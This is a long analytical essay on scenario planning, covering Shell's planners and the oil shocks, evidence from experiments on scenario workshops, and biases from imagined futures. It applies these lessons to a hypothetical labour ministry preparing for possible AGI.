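*Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history by a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, reports that managers often treated the middle of three scenarios as a best guess, and that from 1989 Shell usually wrote two. A ministry that wrote three scenarios, with early, middle and late dates for AGI, could expect the same problem.

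### "It's April 1986"

By 1985 people in the oil industry worried that prices would collapse. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) describes a 1984 scenario in which oil fell to $18 a barrel by 1986 or 1987. The planners could have defended this scenario with the kind of argument Wack had used.

De Geus used a simpler exercise, described in The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning*. While oil was at $28 and rising, the planners brought Shell's top managers together and told them to imagine that it was April 1986 and the price had dropped to $16. They asked what each manager's government would do, what competitors would do, and finally, "And what, if anything, will you do?" The managers were not to discuss whether the price would really fall.

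The energy consultant Daniel Yergin told de Geus that during 1985 boards at other oil companies often discussed a possible fall in prices, but that he knew of no company that had asked what it would do if prices fell (de Geus, 1990, *Stockton Lecture*). De Geus observed that a board can comfortably spend hours discussing whether something will happen without reaching any conclusion.

Several details of the exercise discouraged managers from arguing about how likely the price fall was. The question, as The Systems Thinker gives it, did not explain the fall, so a manager who thought that the producing countries would never let prices drop had no theory to attack. It gave a definite date and price, which made it harder to answer a milder question by accident. And since April 1986 was close, managers could assume that most of what they knew about their staff, contracts and oil fields would still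 be true.

The order of the questions probably helped too. Managers first answered questions about their governments and competitors, which they knew well and had no reason to defend. By the time they reached their own plans, they had already described a world with $16 oil in some detail. The words "if anything" allowed them to answer that they would do nothing, so the exercise didn't commit them to a remedy in advance.

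De Geus wanted managers to explore options separately from deciding on them. In an ordinary board meeting, people soon see whose factory might close. They become afraid of the consequences, start to negotiate, and stop mentioning adventurous ideas. Discussing an imaginary April let them talk before anyone had anything to lose. Wilkinson and Kupers similarly argue that nobody has to be for or against Shell's scenarios in general, because they are stories rather than positions. That holds among colleagues in a private meeting, but British ministers before the 2016 referendum had no reason to expect newspapers to treat a leaked plan as hypothetical.

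De Geus also thought the exercise would make managers more alert, an idea he took from the Swedish neurobiologist David Ingvar. Ingvar suggested that the brain stores plans for possible futures and uses them to pick out the news that matters. For example, most drivers in London will miss a radio report about a walkout at the port of Dover, but a French visitor who plans to catch the ferry that evening will notice it. This is an attractive hypothesis about brains, but de Geus offers little evidence that it also applies to companies.

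The oil price did fall, to about $10 in April 1986, but that alone doesn't show how much the exercise helped Shell. Managers could have answered the three questions just as well if the price had stayed at $28. But they couldn't have decided how much to spend on their answers without considering how likely a fall was, because a cheaper oil platform costs money whether or not prices fall. De Geus's technique postpones the argument about likelihood until people know which decision depends on it, whereas with Wack's technique they have that argument immediately and the manager does half the work.

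### The same two questions about AI

Suppose the labour ministry's official expects AI to bring no major change by 2030, so that the ministry can keep its present software and staff until then. Following Wack, the committee would ask the official to help list what has to be true:

- Unemployment claims stay within what the software can handle.
- Claimants don't use AI to send in more applications and appeals than caseworkers can read.
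- The ministry's fraud checks keep up with AI-generated documents.
- No ordinary recession arrives and uses up whatever capacity is left.

Suppose the official gives these conditions chances of 85%, 75%, 80% and 75%. The forecast is then at most 75% likely, and about 38% likely if the conditions are independent. An official who began by calling major change far-fetched would have to explain those figures or revise them.

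Shell's comfortable forecast needed three unlikely things to happen together, but any one of the committee's conditions could keep claims manageable, so the committee shouldn't call them miracles. AI might stop improving, employers might be slow to adopt it, or people who lost their jobs might quickly find others. Suppose the official gives AI a 50% chance of stalling, slow adoption a 50% chance if AI doesn't stall, and quick re-employment a 40% chance if neither happens. The chance that none of the three happens is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 15%, which is where the 85% came from. The official's view about unemployment could still look sound after this exercise, but the committee would now know that it depends heavily on slow adoption, and could ask what the large employers are buying.

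If the official still wants to argue about the date, the committee could use de Geus's version: "It is 3 June 2030. AI has been doing most office work since January, and unemployment claims have doubled. What has the finance ministry done? What have the largest employers done? And what, if anything, will you do?"

A date more than three years away is harder to imagine than one a few months away, because the minister, the budget and the staff may all have changed by then. The committee could move the date up to June 2027, but the official would find the premise harder to accept and would have no time to replace anything. With the later date, the official might answer that the ministry would switch to its new benefits system. Buying that system takes three years, so the ministry would have to start by June 2027.

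## What scenario planning did for Shell

Shell's planners described an oil crisis a year before one began, and later had managers rehearse for a price collapse that also happened. People who recommend scenario planning often add that this foresight lifted Shell from seventh to second among the world's oil companies. The evidence for that rise is weaker than the evidence for the warnings, and neither is enough to show that scenario planning made Shell money.

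### From seventh to second

The management-training site Mind Tools says Shell went from seventh most profitable oil company to second in a single year. It cites a 2002 book by Kees van der Heijden, a former head of Shell's scenario team. The ranking's origin is unclear, and other accounts measure different things over different periods.

According to strategy+business, Forbes called Shell the "Ugly Sister" in the late 1960s because its finances were weak, and Shell then became one of the industry's two leaders, alongside Exxon. Journalists called the seven largest Western oil companies the Seven Sisters, so descriptions of Shell as "seventh" may be a retelling of "ugliest". Shell almost certainly wasn't seventh in size. Wilkinson and Kupers write that it produced 10% of the world's oil and gas before the crises of the 1970s. If Shell had been the smallest of the seven, together they would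 have produced at least 70%, which is hard to believe.

Cornelius and colleagues provide the most definite figures. The stock market valued Shell at 35% less than Exxon in 1970 and 25% more at the end of 1994, so Shell's value relative to Exxon's nearly doubled. But the comparison reflects everything that happened to either company in those 24 years, including the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and it ends a decade before the article came out. Two of the article's three authors worked for Shell. Cornelius and colleagues also write that the scenarios helped Shell respond quickly to the 1973 embargo, and that this response raised its profit margins to the top of its peer group, but they give no figures for the margins.

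Even a reliable ranking would not show whether or how the scenarios contributed to Shell's place in it. They could have helped Shell foresee a shock, recognise it faster once it had begun, or invest differently beforehand. A document dated before the shock can establish foresight. If Shell recognised the shock faster, it should have acted before rivals who had the same news. Crediting the scenarios with an investment requires evidence that managers would have decided differently without them.

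Shell's planners had some foresight, but not much more than other oil companies had. Scenarios changed a few investments, at least one of which turned out badly. The case that scenarios helped Shell recognize change faster is stronger, but most of the people who attest to this worked for Shell.

### The 1973 oil shock

Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, went back to the original documents. His *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) reports that a Shell study of January 1971 allowed for oil prices of no more than $2.75 a barrel by 1975. By January 1973, the highest price in any of Shell's scenarios was $6.15. That autumn, the embargo raised the price of oil from about $2.50 to $11 within weeks.

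So the planners anticipated the right kind of event, but they expected it two years later than it happened and thought the price might roughly double, when it more than quadrupled. According to strategy+business, they warned during 1972 and early 1973 that oil could reach $10. They may well have said so in meetings, but a figure in a scenario book from the time is better evidence than an article written thirty years later.

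Rivals such as BP had also expected trouble. In *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, a history based on Wack's papers and British government archives, Turnbull (2022) notes that other oil companies also warned governments about shortages. Because rivals shared Shell's foresight, that foresight can't explain why Shell did better.

Shell might still have prepared better. Schoemaker and Phadnis say managers neglected the first scenarios, apparently the 1971 set, because planners had involved too few top leaders. The 1972 scenarios got more attention, but most of Shell's important decision centres still weren't acting on them months later, and the embargo came only about a year after top managers first saw them.

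Given that timetable, scenarios can't have led to some of the decisions that people credit to them. Vecchiato (2019) writes in *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment* that scenarios had prepared Shell for the crisis, and points out that Shell had already begun to diversify by opening a large gas plant in Brunei in 1972. But Shell must have decided to build that plant well before its top managers saw any scenarios.

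A refinery decision is a better example. Cabanes, Roger and Doganova (2023) describe it in *Case study : how Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*. Jan Choufoer, who coordinated Shell's refining, reasoned that if oil became expensive, customers who burned heavy fuel oil for heating would switch to coal or gas, but drivers would have to keep buying petrol. Refiners can turn heavy products into light ones, such as petrol, by a process called cracking. Choufoer proposed adding much more cracking capacity, so that Shell could leave the heavy-fuel customers to its competitors and sell more petrol. The policy was very expensive and made sense only if demand for light and heavy products diverged sharply, as it probably would in the planners' crisis scenarios.

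Cabanes and colleagues conclude that Shell was ready when the crisis hit. But if new cracking units took roughly the five years that Shell's planners allowed for a new facility, units ordered in 1973 would have started running in about 1978, too late for the first oil shock but just in time for the second. The idea was also Choufoer's own, though the scenarios gave him support for it, which may have been what the proposal needed.

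The investment with the clearest link to the early scenarios went badly. In one of the 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power supplied a much larger share of the world's energy. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a gas-cooled nuclear reactor. Jimmy Davidson, the head of planning at the time, recalled that the work of Newland and close colleagues had "resulted directly" in Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the gas-cooled reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought back Shell's share in 1981. The scenarios changed what Shell bought, but in this case the company would have been better off if managers had ignored them.

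The planners did better with the aftermath. In 1975, when most people expected a quick recovery, they described a long period of slow growth, and Cornelius and colleagues say that many Shell managers adapted their decisions to it. Shell's chemicals business was considering a major expansion because demand seemed to be picking up. Jefferson persuaded its planners that customers were only rebuilding their stocks. Anyone in the industry could see the same orders, so it looks like the scenarios helped Shell interpret them.

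In its own history of the scenarios, Shell (2013) says it gained billions of dollars by selling refineries and other installations or not replacing them. Jefferson recalls that the scenario team influenced large decisions mainly by curbing "ill-founded optimism for heavy investment". The two accounts are consistent, but a company can easily overestimate what it saved by not building something.

### The Iranian revolution

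According to strategy+business, scenario planning also alerted Shell's managing directors to the price shock of 1979, which followed the revolution in Iran. Jefferson disagrees. In March 1976, he had a hunch that opponents of the Shah of Iran would eventually overthrow him, but only one member of the scenario team, Hans DuMoulin, took the idea seriously. The scenarios of June 1978 did mention a political "accident", such as a coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran, but Jefferson says Wack and Newland, whom he calls "incorrigible optimists", paid too little attention to the risk.

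Jefferson's account makes him look good, and he admits he had only a hunch. Still, a passing mention of a coup in one of two countries is weak evidence that Shell foresaw a revolution.

Shell's preparations for the 1973 shock may also have left it well placed for the one in 1979, which its senior planners hadn't taken seriously. When prices rose again, eventually to $37, Shell was already more frugal than it had been before 1973, and according to strategy+business this helped it even more than it had the first time. Any extra cracking capacity would have helped too.

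By then Jefferson had moved to Shell's European organisation. In November 1979 it issued a scenario called "Hard Times", in which the price rise caused a recession and prices then fell. In 1981 senior managers were encouraging refinery planners to make a case for expansion, and Jefferson used the scenario to talk them out of it. This may be the best example of a scenario improving an investment decision before a shock, but the account again comes from the person who takes credit for it.

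### The price collapse of 1986

From 1982, Shell's central planners included a sharp fall in oil prices in their scenarios. That year Newland recited "Humpty Dumpty" to the managing directors to describe what would happen to OPEC, the producing countries' cartel. Together with the $18 scenario of 1984 and de Geus's exercise, these warnings gave Shell more notice of this shock than of any other.

Shell's response to the warning is less clear. Jefferson thinks that Wack and Newland prepared too late for the consequences of the fall. Wilkinson and Kupers write that top management largely ignored the 1980s scenarios, which dealt with global growth and shifts in power. Some people blamed planners for not listening to executives, and others blamed a lack of material about energy or Shell itself. Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* describes a rift that formed as the planners came to believe that dependence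 on cheap fossil fuels was ending, a message that must have been unwelcome at an oil company. Managers could have ignored all this and still used the price scenarios, but apart from the 1981 refinery decision, there is little evidence that those scenarios changed how they invested.

The slump set off a series of takeovers that, according to strategy+business, eventually absorbed three of Shell's rivals among the Seven Sisters. But Exxon, which didn't have Shell's planners, also survived.

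### The end of the Soviet Union

In 1982 Shell's planners questioned how long the Soviet Union would last. In a scenario called "Devolution", Central and Eastern Europe gradually opened up because they needed technology and consumer goods. Cornelius and colleagues count the Soviet collapse among the changes that Shell anticipated, while Schoemaker and Phadnis list Shell among the many organisations that failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989. Both can be right, because the scenario described a gradual opening rather than a sudden collapse.

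Vecchiato studied what Shell did next in Russia, using company documents and 26 interviews with Shell managers, industry experts and consultants. In 1994 Shell became the first large energy company to sign a production-sharing contract with the Russian government, for oil and gas off the island of Sakhalin. After Vladimir Putin became president, the planners wrote one scenario in which the new government stayed friendly to foreign investors and another in which it wanted control of the country's energy. Early in 2003, before committing to a second phase it expected to cost $10 billion, Shell asked the government for an official letter promising to honour the contract. It got the letter and went ahead in May.

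The scenarios missed some of the major events that followed, but Vecchiato argues that they had prepared managers to notice changes and respond faster than other foreign companies. In 2009 Shell became the first foreign company to produce and export gas from Russia. This is the most detailed evidence that scenarios sped up recognition, but it is a single case, and most of the managers who remembered the scenarios as useful had helped to write or use them. The letter protected Shell less than the company must have hoped, since the state company Gazprom took a controlling stake in the project a few years later.

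### Other reasons Shell might have done well

Shell's higher profits after 1973 are weak evidence that its planning helped, because profits rose across the whole industry. Oil companies made so much money from the price rise that people called it the "OPEC gift". Only an advantage over other oil companies would need an explanation specific to Shell, and several are possible.

Shell had long sold more oil than it produced and bought the difference from others, so when governments took over oil concessions, it had less to lose than companies that depended on their own Middle Eastern wells. Being short of crude also gave Shell good reason to get as much petrol as it could from each barrel, so it might have adopted Choufoer's policy without any scenarios. But relying on other people's oil is a disadvantage in an embargo, so Shell's shortage of its own crude probably explains more about its position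 over the following decade than about the winter of 1973.

Shell was also unusually decentralised. It had two parent companies, two headquarters and a committee of managing directors instead of a chief executive. Its national companies largely ran themselves, so local managers could adapt without waiting for London. Wilkinson and Kupers see this structure as a reason Shell needed scenarios, because nobody at the top could impose a view of the future. If they are right, the structure and the scenarios worked together, and it makes little sense to credit one over the other.

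The planners were also lucky in their timing. Shell issued its crisis scenarios in January 1973, and the oil embargo began that October. If it had come in 1980, managers would have had seven years to decide that the planners were alarmists.

### Who told the story

Fosbrook's doctoral dissertation, *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017), calls the connection between the scenarios and Shell's financial success "questionable" and traces how the story spread. In 1989, the journalist Art Kleiner wrote the main account of Wack as a corporate heretic. According to Fosbrook, Kleiner then ghostwrote the two best-known books by former Shell planners, Peter Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View* and de Geus's *The Living Company*. Kleiner also wrote the strategy+business article, so several accounts that seem to confirm one another share a writer. Former Shell planners also donated the only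 public collection of the company's scenario papers, so outside researchers have had to rely on what insiders chose to keep.

Turnbull accepts much of this but thinks it goes too far, because Wack's papers show that the forecasts did influence the company. The clearest example in Turnbull's account is that Shell's leaders decided to warn the governments of oil-consuming countries, though this isn't evidence that the forecasts led to better investments.

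Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario work. As former Shell employees, they had good reason to report success, yet they found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies. They think that scenarios about a particular country or project led to better decisions, and that the famous global ones helped only indirectly. Their judgement deserves more weight than Wack's claim that the 1972 scenarios let Shell foresee the price rise, or the footnote about Exxon.

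### Scenarios for governments

Some of the scenarios' value to Shell may have come from their influence on people outside the company. Andersson argues that Shell meant them partly to persuade governments and the public that the world still needed large private oil companies. In late 1971 David Barran, the chairman of Shell's British parent company, discussed some of the early scenario work with the prime minister, Edward Heath.

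In May 1973 the planners wrote a report on a severe oil crisis. The report, known inside Shell as the "Pink Book", urged consuming countries to waste less energy. Turnbull explains that Shell gave this advice, which was odd for an oil company, because it feared both producing and consuming countries would take "extreme policies", including nationalisation, if oil ran short. A country that could manage with less oil would have less reason to panic. Wack and other planners were visiting governments with this message in October 1973, when the embargo began. Turnbull argues that Shell's ideas went on to shape the Heath government's response.

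Governments were willing to listen to Shell's scenarios. In March 1975 Jefferson and a colleague arrived at the US federal energy agency in Washington, where an official showed them into a small office. Once he understood that they hadn't come for a subsidy, he asked them to return that afternoon, and they found nearly 250 people waiting to hear the scenarios.

This makes it harder to judge whether the scenarios worked. If they discouraged a government from nationalising Shell's business, they may have been worth more than any refinery decision, but that benefit wouldn't appear in a list of Shell's investments. A scenario written partly to persuade outsiders is also less reliable evidence of what the company expected.

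### What Shell changed

After the first scenarios failed, senior leaders took more responsibility for the next ones. Schoemaker and Phadnis think the later scenarios were perhaps less brilliant but had a far deeper impact. Besides senior support, Shell also needed to train people, coordinate the work and redesign its planning system.

Managers had lost interest in scenarios in the 1980s, so when van der Heijden took over the scenario team in 1988, he began by interviewing Shell's leaders about what worried them. His successor, Joseph Jaworski, spent six months on more than 100 interviews, each lasting three or four hours. Wilkinson and Kupers report that leaders have since rarely dismissed scenarios as irrelevant or too dangerous to share, although they have sometimes asked for rewrites. However, planners who listen this carefully to executives may end up telling them what they already think.

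By 1988 planners were also regularly writing "focused" scenarios for particular countries and businesses, and later for single projects. Anyone who proposed a large investment had to show that it would hold up in both the global scenarios and the relevant focused one, so managers could no longer listen to a presentation and then carry on as before. *Integrating scenarios into strategic planning at Royal Dutch/Shell* (Schoemaker and van der Heijden, 1992) describes changes meant to make scenarios more meaningful to line managers and to bring what business units had learned into planning for the whole group.

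Shell found that it couldn't produce good thinking on a timetable. When it required every business unit to respond to the global scenarios at the same time, the quality of the responses varied. Wack called this kind of planning a "corporate rain dance", a ritual that some people enjoy very much but that has no effect on the weather. In the 2000s Shell stopped writing scenarios on a fixed schedule and updated them as needed. In 2008 its planners presented scenarios of recession and recovery to the executive committee within days of Lehman Brothers' collapse. They used an energy model built for the previous year's scenarios. Those scenarios had not accounted for America's shale-gas boom.

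The labour ministry could easily copy Shell's rule for large investments. Before the ministry signed a contract for new benefits software, the official would have to show how the system would cope if AGI arrived in 2028, in 2035 or never. If the official also recorded what the ministry would have bought without the scenarios, the committee could check a few years later whether the scenarios had changed the purchase. Nobody can now check this for most of what Shell decided in 1973.

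## What experiments show about scenario planning

Researchers can test scenario planning more directly than Shell's history allows, by asking people about an investment before and after they work through a scenario, or by giving scenarios to one group and not another. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenario planning. But more than thirty years later, in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three experiments on whether it influenced managers' judgement, and the participants in all three were students.

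Most writing on scenario planning explains how to do it and asserts that it works. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, observe that the literature rarely offers robust evidence for the features it recommends. Another review, *Scenario planning as organizational intervention*, calls the research "Populist Science", meaning useful to practitioners but not very rigorous.

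### Thirty-year investments in roads and ports

Phadnis and colleagues ran three experiments with working professionals. An American state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency each chose investments to assess, such as highways and rail lines. They invited people who knew the subject, including owners of freight companies, transport executives and government planners, and told them the agency would use their views to plan for the next 30 years.

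The workshops took a full day and followed the same steps:

1. A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment, and how confident they were.
2. The researchers assigned the experts at random to three or four scenarios, with a similar mix of organisations in each group. The experts read about their scenario, watched a video set in it and discussed what the region would need.
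3. Each expert divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that scenario, and vetoed between one and three as wasteful. The experts then answered the original questions again.
4. After lunch, the groups compared their votes and looked for investments that were useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none. The experts then answered the questions once more.

At the port, 71% of the experts' judgements changed after they had worked through a single scenario. Some experts changed their recommendation and others only became more or less confident in it. The changes tended to follow how the investment had fared in the expert's own scenario:

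| The group's verdict on the investment | Judgements that changed | Became more favourable | Became less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful in the scenario | 62 | 63% | 37% |
| Neither | 156 | 48% | 52% |
| Wasteful in the scenario | 70 | 31% | 69% |

The experiment had no control group, so some of these changes probably had nothing to do with the scenarios. People who answer the same question twice on a seven-point scale often give slightly different answers. That would explain why the judgements in the middle row split almost evenly. The top and bottom rows are better evidence that the scenarios had an effect, because random changes wouldn't favour the investments that suited the scenario.

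But the experts themselves voted on which investments counted as useful. An expert who came to like a rail line during the discussion would have voted for it and then recommended it, whether the scenario or a persuasive colleague had changed their mind.

If the scenario did change their minds, whoever chooses it has some influence over the answer. A labour ministry official will probably become keener on training temporary caseworkers after working through only a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2028, and less keen after working through only one without AGI. A committee that wants the official's own judgement should therefore provide more than one scenario.

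### Flexibility and confidence

At the federal agency, 27 experts chose how to invest in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ports. The four options ranged from committing to specific projects, which was the least flexible, to setting money aside for that kind of infrastructure without saying how to spend it. Before the workshop, the experts chose specific projects 65% of the time. After seeing all the scenarios, they did so 50% of the time, and the share choosing the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%.

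The shift is large, but less certain than the researchers' significance test implies. The test treated all 351 choices as independent, although each expert made 13 of them. The experts may also have guessed which answer the organisers would like, because the questionnaire pointed out which options were more flexible and they had spent part of the day looking for investments that worked in several scenarios.

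Flexibility isn't always an improvement either. The labour ministry, for example, might sign a contract for new benefits software with an option to double its capacity later. It would pay extra for that option and lose the money if claims never rose. Phadnis and colleagues measured which investments the experts preferred, and nobody yet knows which will look best in 30 years.

The evidence is contradictory on whether scenarios reduce overconfidence, although people often recommend them for that purpose. Phadnis and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with opposite results. Paul Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less sure. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek asked undergraduates to forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead, and found that those who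 had used scenarios were more confident than a control group.

The transport experts' confidence hardly changed. At the port it averaged 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after the experts had seen every scenario, even though 70% of their individual judgements about investments had changed. The state transport department's experts showed no significant overall change in confidence either.

The experts who started out most certain were the hardest to influence. At the port, only 37% of the judgements that experts had called certain changed after one scenario, about half the overall rate. This is partly because someone who already supports an investment with complete certainty can't become more favourable on the researchers' scale. But if the scale doesn't explain the whole difference, a single workshop will have the least effect on the officials who are surest that AGI won't arrive.

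### Giving up a strategy that used to work

Changing someone's opinion of an investment is easier than getting them to abandon a strategy that has served them well. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) tested whether imagining different futures helps people switch, using a business simulation of several rounds in which players had to change strategy partway through to succeed. Players who had imagined several different futures for their industry were more likely to switch to the winning strategy. Imagining these futures seems to have worked by making players believe in a new strategy, rather than by directly changing what they did.

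Scenario planning helped players less when they had been very successful with the old strategy. Leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center, who rejected their planners' scenarios in 2006, had a similar history of success. The players' jobs and standing didn't depend on the old strategy, so the game may make switching look easier than it is.

The researchers also designed the game so that switching strategies was correct, but in real decisions the old strategy is sometimes still the best one. Shell's early scenarios encouraged it to buy into a nuclear reactor business that it later gave up, and a player equally willing to try something new would have scored well in the game. A more demanding test would include some games in which keeping the old strategy wins, to find out whether scenarios help people recognise when to change or just make them more willing to change.

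Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently, for example as losses instead of gains. Among 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that participants rated this quality themselves. An interesting exercise may make people feel better about their decisions without improving them.

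In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery under considerable uncertainty, using software that presented the future as either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options similarly, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that performed well across the full range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst ones. This is probably the most encouraging result for a ministry looking for robust actions, since the forecast group also had software to help with the decision.

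### Whether companies that look ahead do better

Experiments last hours or days, but planning is supposed to help over years. Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, surveyed large European companies in late 2008 and checked their 2015 results. Managers answered 35 questions about how their company gathered and used information about the future, and 10 about how complex and changeable its business environment was.

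The researchers compared the two sets of answers, because a company in a stable industry needs less foresight. They called a company "vigilant" if it had about as much as it needed, "neurotic" if it had more, and "vulnerable" or "in danger" if it had less. Of the 83 companies with usable answers, 36% were vigilant.

Seven years later, the vigilant companies made up 63% of the companies whose profitability was in the top fifth of their industry, but only 24% of those in the bottom fifth. Their average profitability was 16%, compared with an average of 12%. Among the 42 publicly listed companies, the vigilant ones had grown in market value by 75% on average since 2008, three times the average for the whole sample.

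These differences come from few companies. Rohrbeck and Kum had profit figures for 70, of which only about 20 were vigilant, so a single company could shift that group's result by five percentage points. They treated any difference above 15 percentage points (three companies in a group of 20) as significant instead of calculating how easily it could have arisen by chance.

Well-run companies might also have both good foresight and good profits, without one causing the other. To check for this, Rohrbeck and Kum compared companies' foresight with their profitability in 2008, and found that the most profitable companies were less prepared than the least profitable. They suggest that successful companies see less need to prepare.

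That check is useful, but companies that are doing unusually badly often recover somewhat whatever they do, so if vigilant companies started from a worse position, some of their improvement might have happened anyway. An ordinary recovery wouldn't easily explain why they finished ahead, but good managers who took over struggling companies shortly before the survey could explain both the foresight and the later profits.

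Even if foresight did cause the profits, scenarios might have contributed little, because the survey also covered practices such as scouting for technology and experimenting with new products. One successful carmaker in the study had scouting teams in Silicon Valley, Asia and Berlin, and developed models that appealed to young drivers. A labour ministry could copy the scouting without writing any scenarios. The neurotic companies' market value fell by 6% on average, so more foresight may not always be better, but there were so few of these companies that the fall could easily be chance.

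Phadnis and colleagues mention a 2001 field study by Phelps and others that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits. They caution that the link may exist because stronger companies are more likely to use scenario planning.

Investors seem to value scenario work, at least on climate change. Ding, Jona and colleagues (2025), in *Are climate scenario analysis disclosures valued by investors?*, studied American companies that voluntarily disclosed climate information between 2018 and 2022. According to the University of Melbourne's *Beyond Disclosure*, investors put a higher value on companies that analysed scenarios, especially if they used the analysis in their strategy. But companies chose whether to do the analysis and what to say about it, and a company with capable managers and money to spare is more likely to do the analysis and also to be worth more anyway.

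### Scenarios written to satisfy a rule

Wade and others studied 24 large Australian companies from six sectors that climate change is likely to affect. Many of the companies treated their mandated climate scenarios as a box-ticking exercise. Chermack and colleagues report that the companies' assumptions about warming and their sources of data varied so much that investors would have struggled to compare them. Some companies also relied on outside consultants, which Wade's team thinks may have reduced how much they learned.

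Public reports can also overstate what scenarios achieved, for example by saying that a scenario "informed" a decision that managers had already made. Interviews can help check this. In a study for the FRC, which regulates company reporting in Britain, researchers interviewed 44 people at 16 companies and found that the companies did much of their climate scenario work because of disclosure requirements. But managers who have just spent months on an exercise may be reluctant to tell an interviewer it was useless.

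The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research on scenario planning and found that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy. They may contain irrelevant information or lack the support of the people who would have to act, or the public body may have no routine for using them. So if Parliament orders the labour ministry to write AGI scenarios, whoever is responsible for buying the benefits software should write them.

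### Why an imagined future seems likelier

Scenarios can also mislead people who use them carefully. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory were more likely to expect one than those who imagined a Ford victory, even though the exercise gave them no new information about voters.

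In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviewed many experiments and found that people who explain or imagine an outcome generally become more confident that it will happen. He proposed that they temporarily treat the outcome as true to do the task. In his account, this makes them see the problem differently, interpret ambiguous evidence as favouring the outcome and look for more evidence that fits it. When they then judge how likely the outcome is, they don't completely return to their earlier point of view.

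This is awkward for anyone who recommends conditional scenarios, because Koehler's description closely resembles the Ramsey test. An official who supposes that AGI arrives in 2030 has to treat it as true for a while, and may afterwards think it more likely just because they did so. A sceptic who suspects that an AI scenario is an attempt to persuade therefore has some grounds, since it may persuade people even if its author only wanted to test a plan.

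Some increase in the official's estimate may be reasonable, since they might notice a route to AGI that they had overlooked. But an unjustified increase can lead to a bad purchase. Suppose a step costs €80 million and would save €1 billion if AGI arrived by 2030. The expected saving exceeds the cost if the chance of that is above 8%. An official who put the chance at 5% before the exercise and 10% after it would now approve the spending without having learned anything about AI.

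Stories in which each event causes the next are particularly persuasive. Wright and Goodwin explain in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* that people who imagine such a chain judge the whole sequence more likely than their own estimates for the separate events imply. Causal stories are still useful despite this weakness, because a planner needs to know how one event leads to another to see where the ministry could intervene.

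### Adding a second future, and then many

Thinking about an alternative reduces the effect. In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Edward Hirt and Keith Markman asked participants to explain either one or two hypothetical outcomes, and then to judge how likely the outcomes were. Explaining two outcomes reduced the effect, even when the second wasn't the opposite of the first. People who had considered one alternative apparently went on to think of others by themselves. The reduction depended on participants finding the alternative plausible.

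An official who works through AGI in 2028, AGI in 2035 and no AGI at all should therefore come away less biased than one who works through only the first. But the official has to take each future seriously. Wright and Goodwin add that participants tend to build scenarios from familiar economic quantities, such as interest and exchange rates. An exercise built that way can strengthen the mental models it was supposed to challenge. Three versions of the ministry's usual forecast, with slightly different unemployment rates, would do little to reduce the official's bias.

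Considering more scenarios doesn't always improve people's probability estimates. Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from roughly 280 experts on politics and economics, and also had experts work through scenarios for questions such as whether Canada would stay together. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reports that the probabilities they gave afterwards added up to more than one, although the probabilities of a complete set of mutually exclusive futures must add up to exactly one. Imagining each future in detail had made it seem more likely, and the experts didn't lower their probabilities for the other futures to compensate. The more open-minded experts, who were generally the better forecasters, were more prone to this error.

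For example, an official might give these answers before and after a day spent on three futures:

| When AGI arrives | Before | After | After, scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| From 2031 to 2040 | 30% | 45% | 35% |
| Later or never | 60% | 65% | 50% |
| Total | 100% | 130% | 100% |

In this invented example, dividing each answer by 1.3 makes the total 100%, but the chance of AGI by 2030 is still 50% higher than it was that morning, because the most vivid future gained the most. So Tetlock's results don't contradict Hirt and Markman's. Considering a second future can stop people from favouring the first, while considering a long series of futures can still raise their estimates for all of them.

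The ministry could avoid much of the problem by asking for probabilities before the exercise, or by getting them from people who won't take part. It would base the budget on those probabilities rather than on any given afterwards. If the exercise reveals a real reason to change a probability, the official should be able to write the reason down.

### How detail makes a story less likely

Suppose a scenario tells how AI doubles unemployment claims in ten steps. A company trains a much better model, its agents learn to do office work reliably, large employers buy them, and so on. Each step is 85% likely if the earlier ones have happened. A reader who checks them one at a time will find nothing to object to. But the chance that all ten happen is

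0.85 × 0.85 × … × 0.85 = 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20,

or about 20%. With 20 such steps it would be about 4%. For the ten-step story to be more likely than not, each step would have to be at least 93% likely.

Details usually make a story more convincing, because the reader can picture it and see how it fits together, but they also give it more ways to be wrong. Wright and Goodwin point out that any fully detailed scenario has a tiny chance of coming true exactly as written, and critics have made the same complaint about *AI 2027*. Wack used this reasoning against the forecast of Shell's managers when he listed the miracles it would require.

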